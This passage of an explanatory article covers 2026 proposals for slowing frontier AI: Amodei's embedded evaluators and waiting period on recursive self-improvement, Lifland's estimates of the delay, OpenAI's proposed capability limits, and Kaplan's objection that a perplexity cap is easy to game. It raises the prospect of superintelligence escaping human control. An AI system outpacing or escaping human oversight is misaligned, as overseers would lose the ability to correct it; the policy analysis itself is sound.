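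The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay was really an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The writer Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the basis of its lead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale.

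Karpf's best point was that the evaluators have no power over a company that has invited them in. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish it. METR, by contrast, had to accept Anthropic's redactions to its report that autumn.

Amodei wanted government regulation as well as self-regulation. In June, he had asked for the government to have the power to block models. On the day of the September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, repeated that request and also asked for a national law requiring tests. The evaluators were the part that Anthropic could start without waiting for Congress.

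### How much time would his plan buy?

Amodei's November essay was more specific. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

Under the speed limit, a company that built a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its next models, and a government agency could lengthen that period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Anthropic also voluntarily committed to experiment with a 14-day waiting period and to delay a pre-training run by six weeks.

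A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work at 1.5 times their unaided speed and the new one at 2 times. In a 75-day waiting period they do 112.5 days' worth of unaided work instead of 150. Once they have the new model, they make up the missing 37.5 days' worth in about 19 days, so the wait sets them back by about 19 days. These delays add up over successive models, and they are longer when each model is a bigger improvement on the last.

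Lifland, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, used a much more detailed model to estimate the effects. If a 60–90-day waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day period, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pre-training would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these figures are middle estimates from wide ranges.

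By these estimates, the measures would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted in September. Even the full waiting period would add less than half a year, and Anthropic's own commitments would add only a few weeks. Amodei allowed for longer waiting periods and other limits, so the plan could expand. But given these estimates, it is hard to argue that he was trying to end the exponential.

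Lifland supports the waiting period but wants much more. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He also favours capping the compute companies may use for AI research. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he seems to expect most of that reduction to come from a domestic slowdown.

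Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and pulling others along. Amodei had conceded in a footnote that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for staying in front, especially since Amodei says everyone is going too fast.

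### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their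 understanding.

Any such limit needs a measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier, called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For each word (strictly, each token), take the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Then

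loss = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

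Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work with OpenAI on common measures. Loss had fallen over time at both companies, but Kaplan argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

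The first objection is serious because loss depends only on pre-training, so a limit on it would not account for what models gain in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning. Programming is also the skill that most speeds up AI research. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models got better at the work that had alarmed Amodei in September.

Amodei's waiting period avoids that problem because it restricts what a company does with a new model, no matter how the company trained it. But someone still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last, which again requires a measure of ability. Both companies were trying to control progress that they expected to continue past human level, and they had not agreed on how to measure it.
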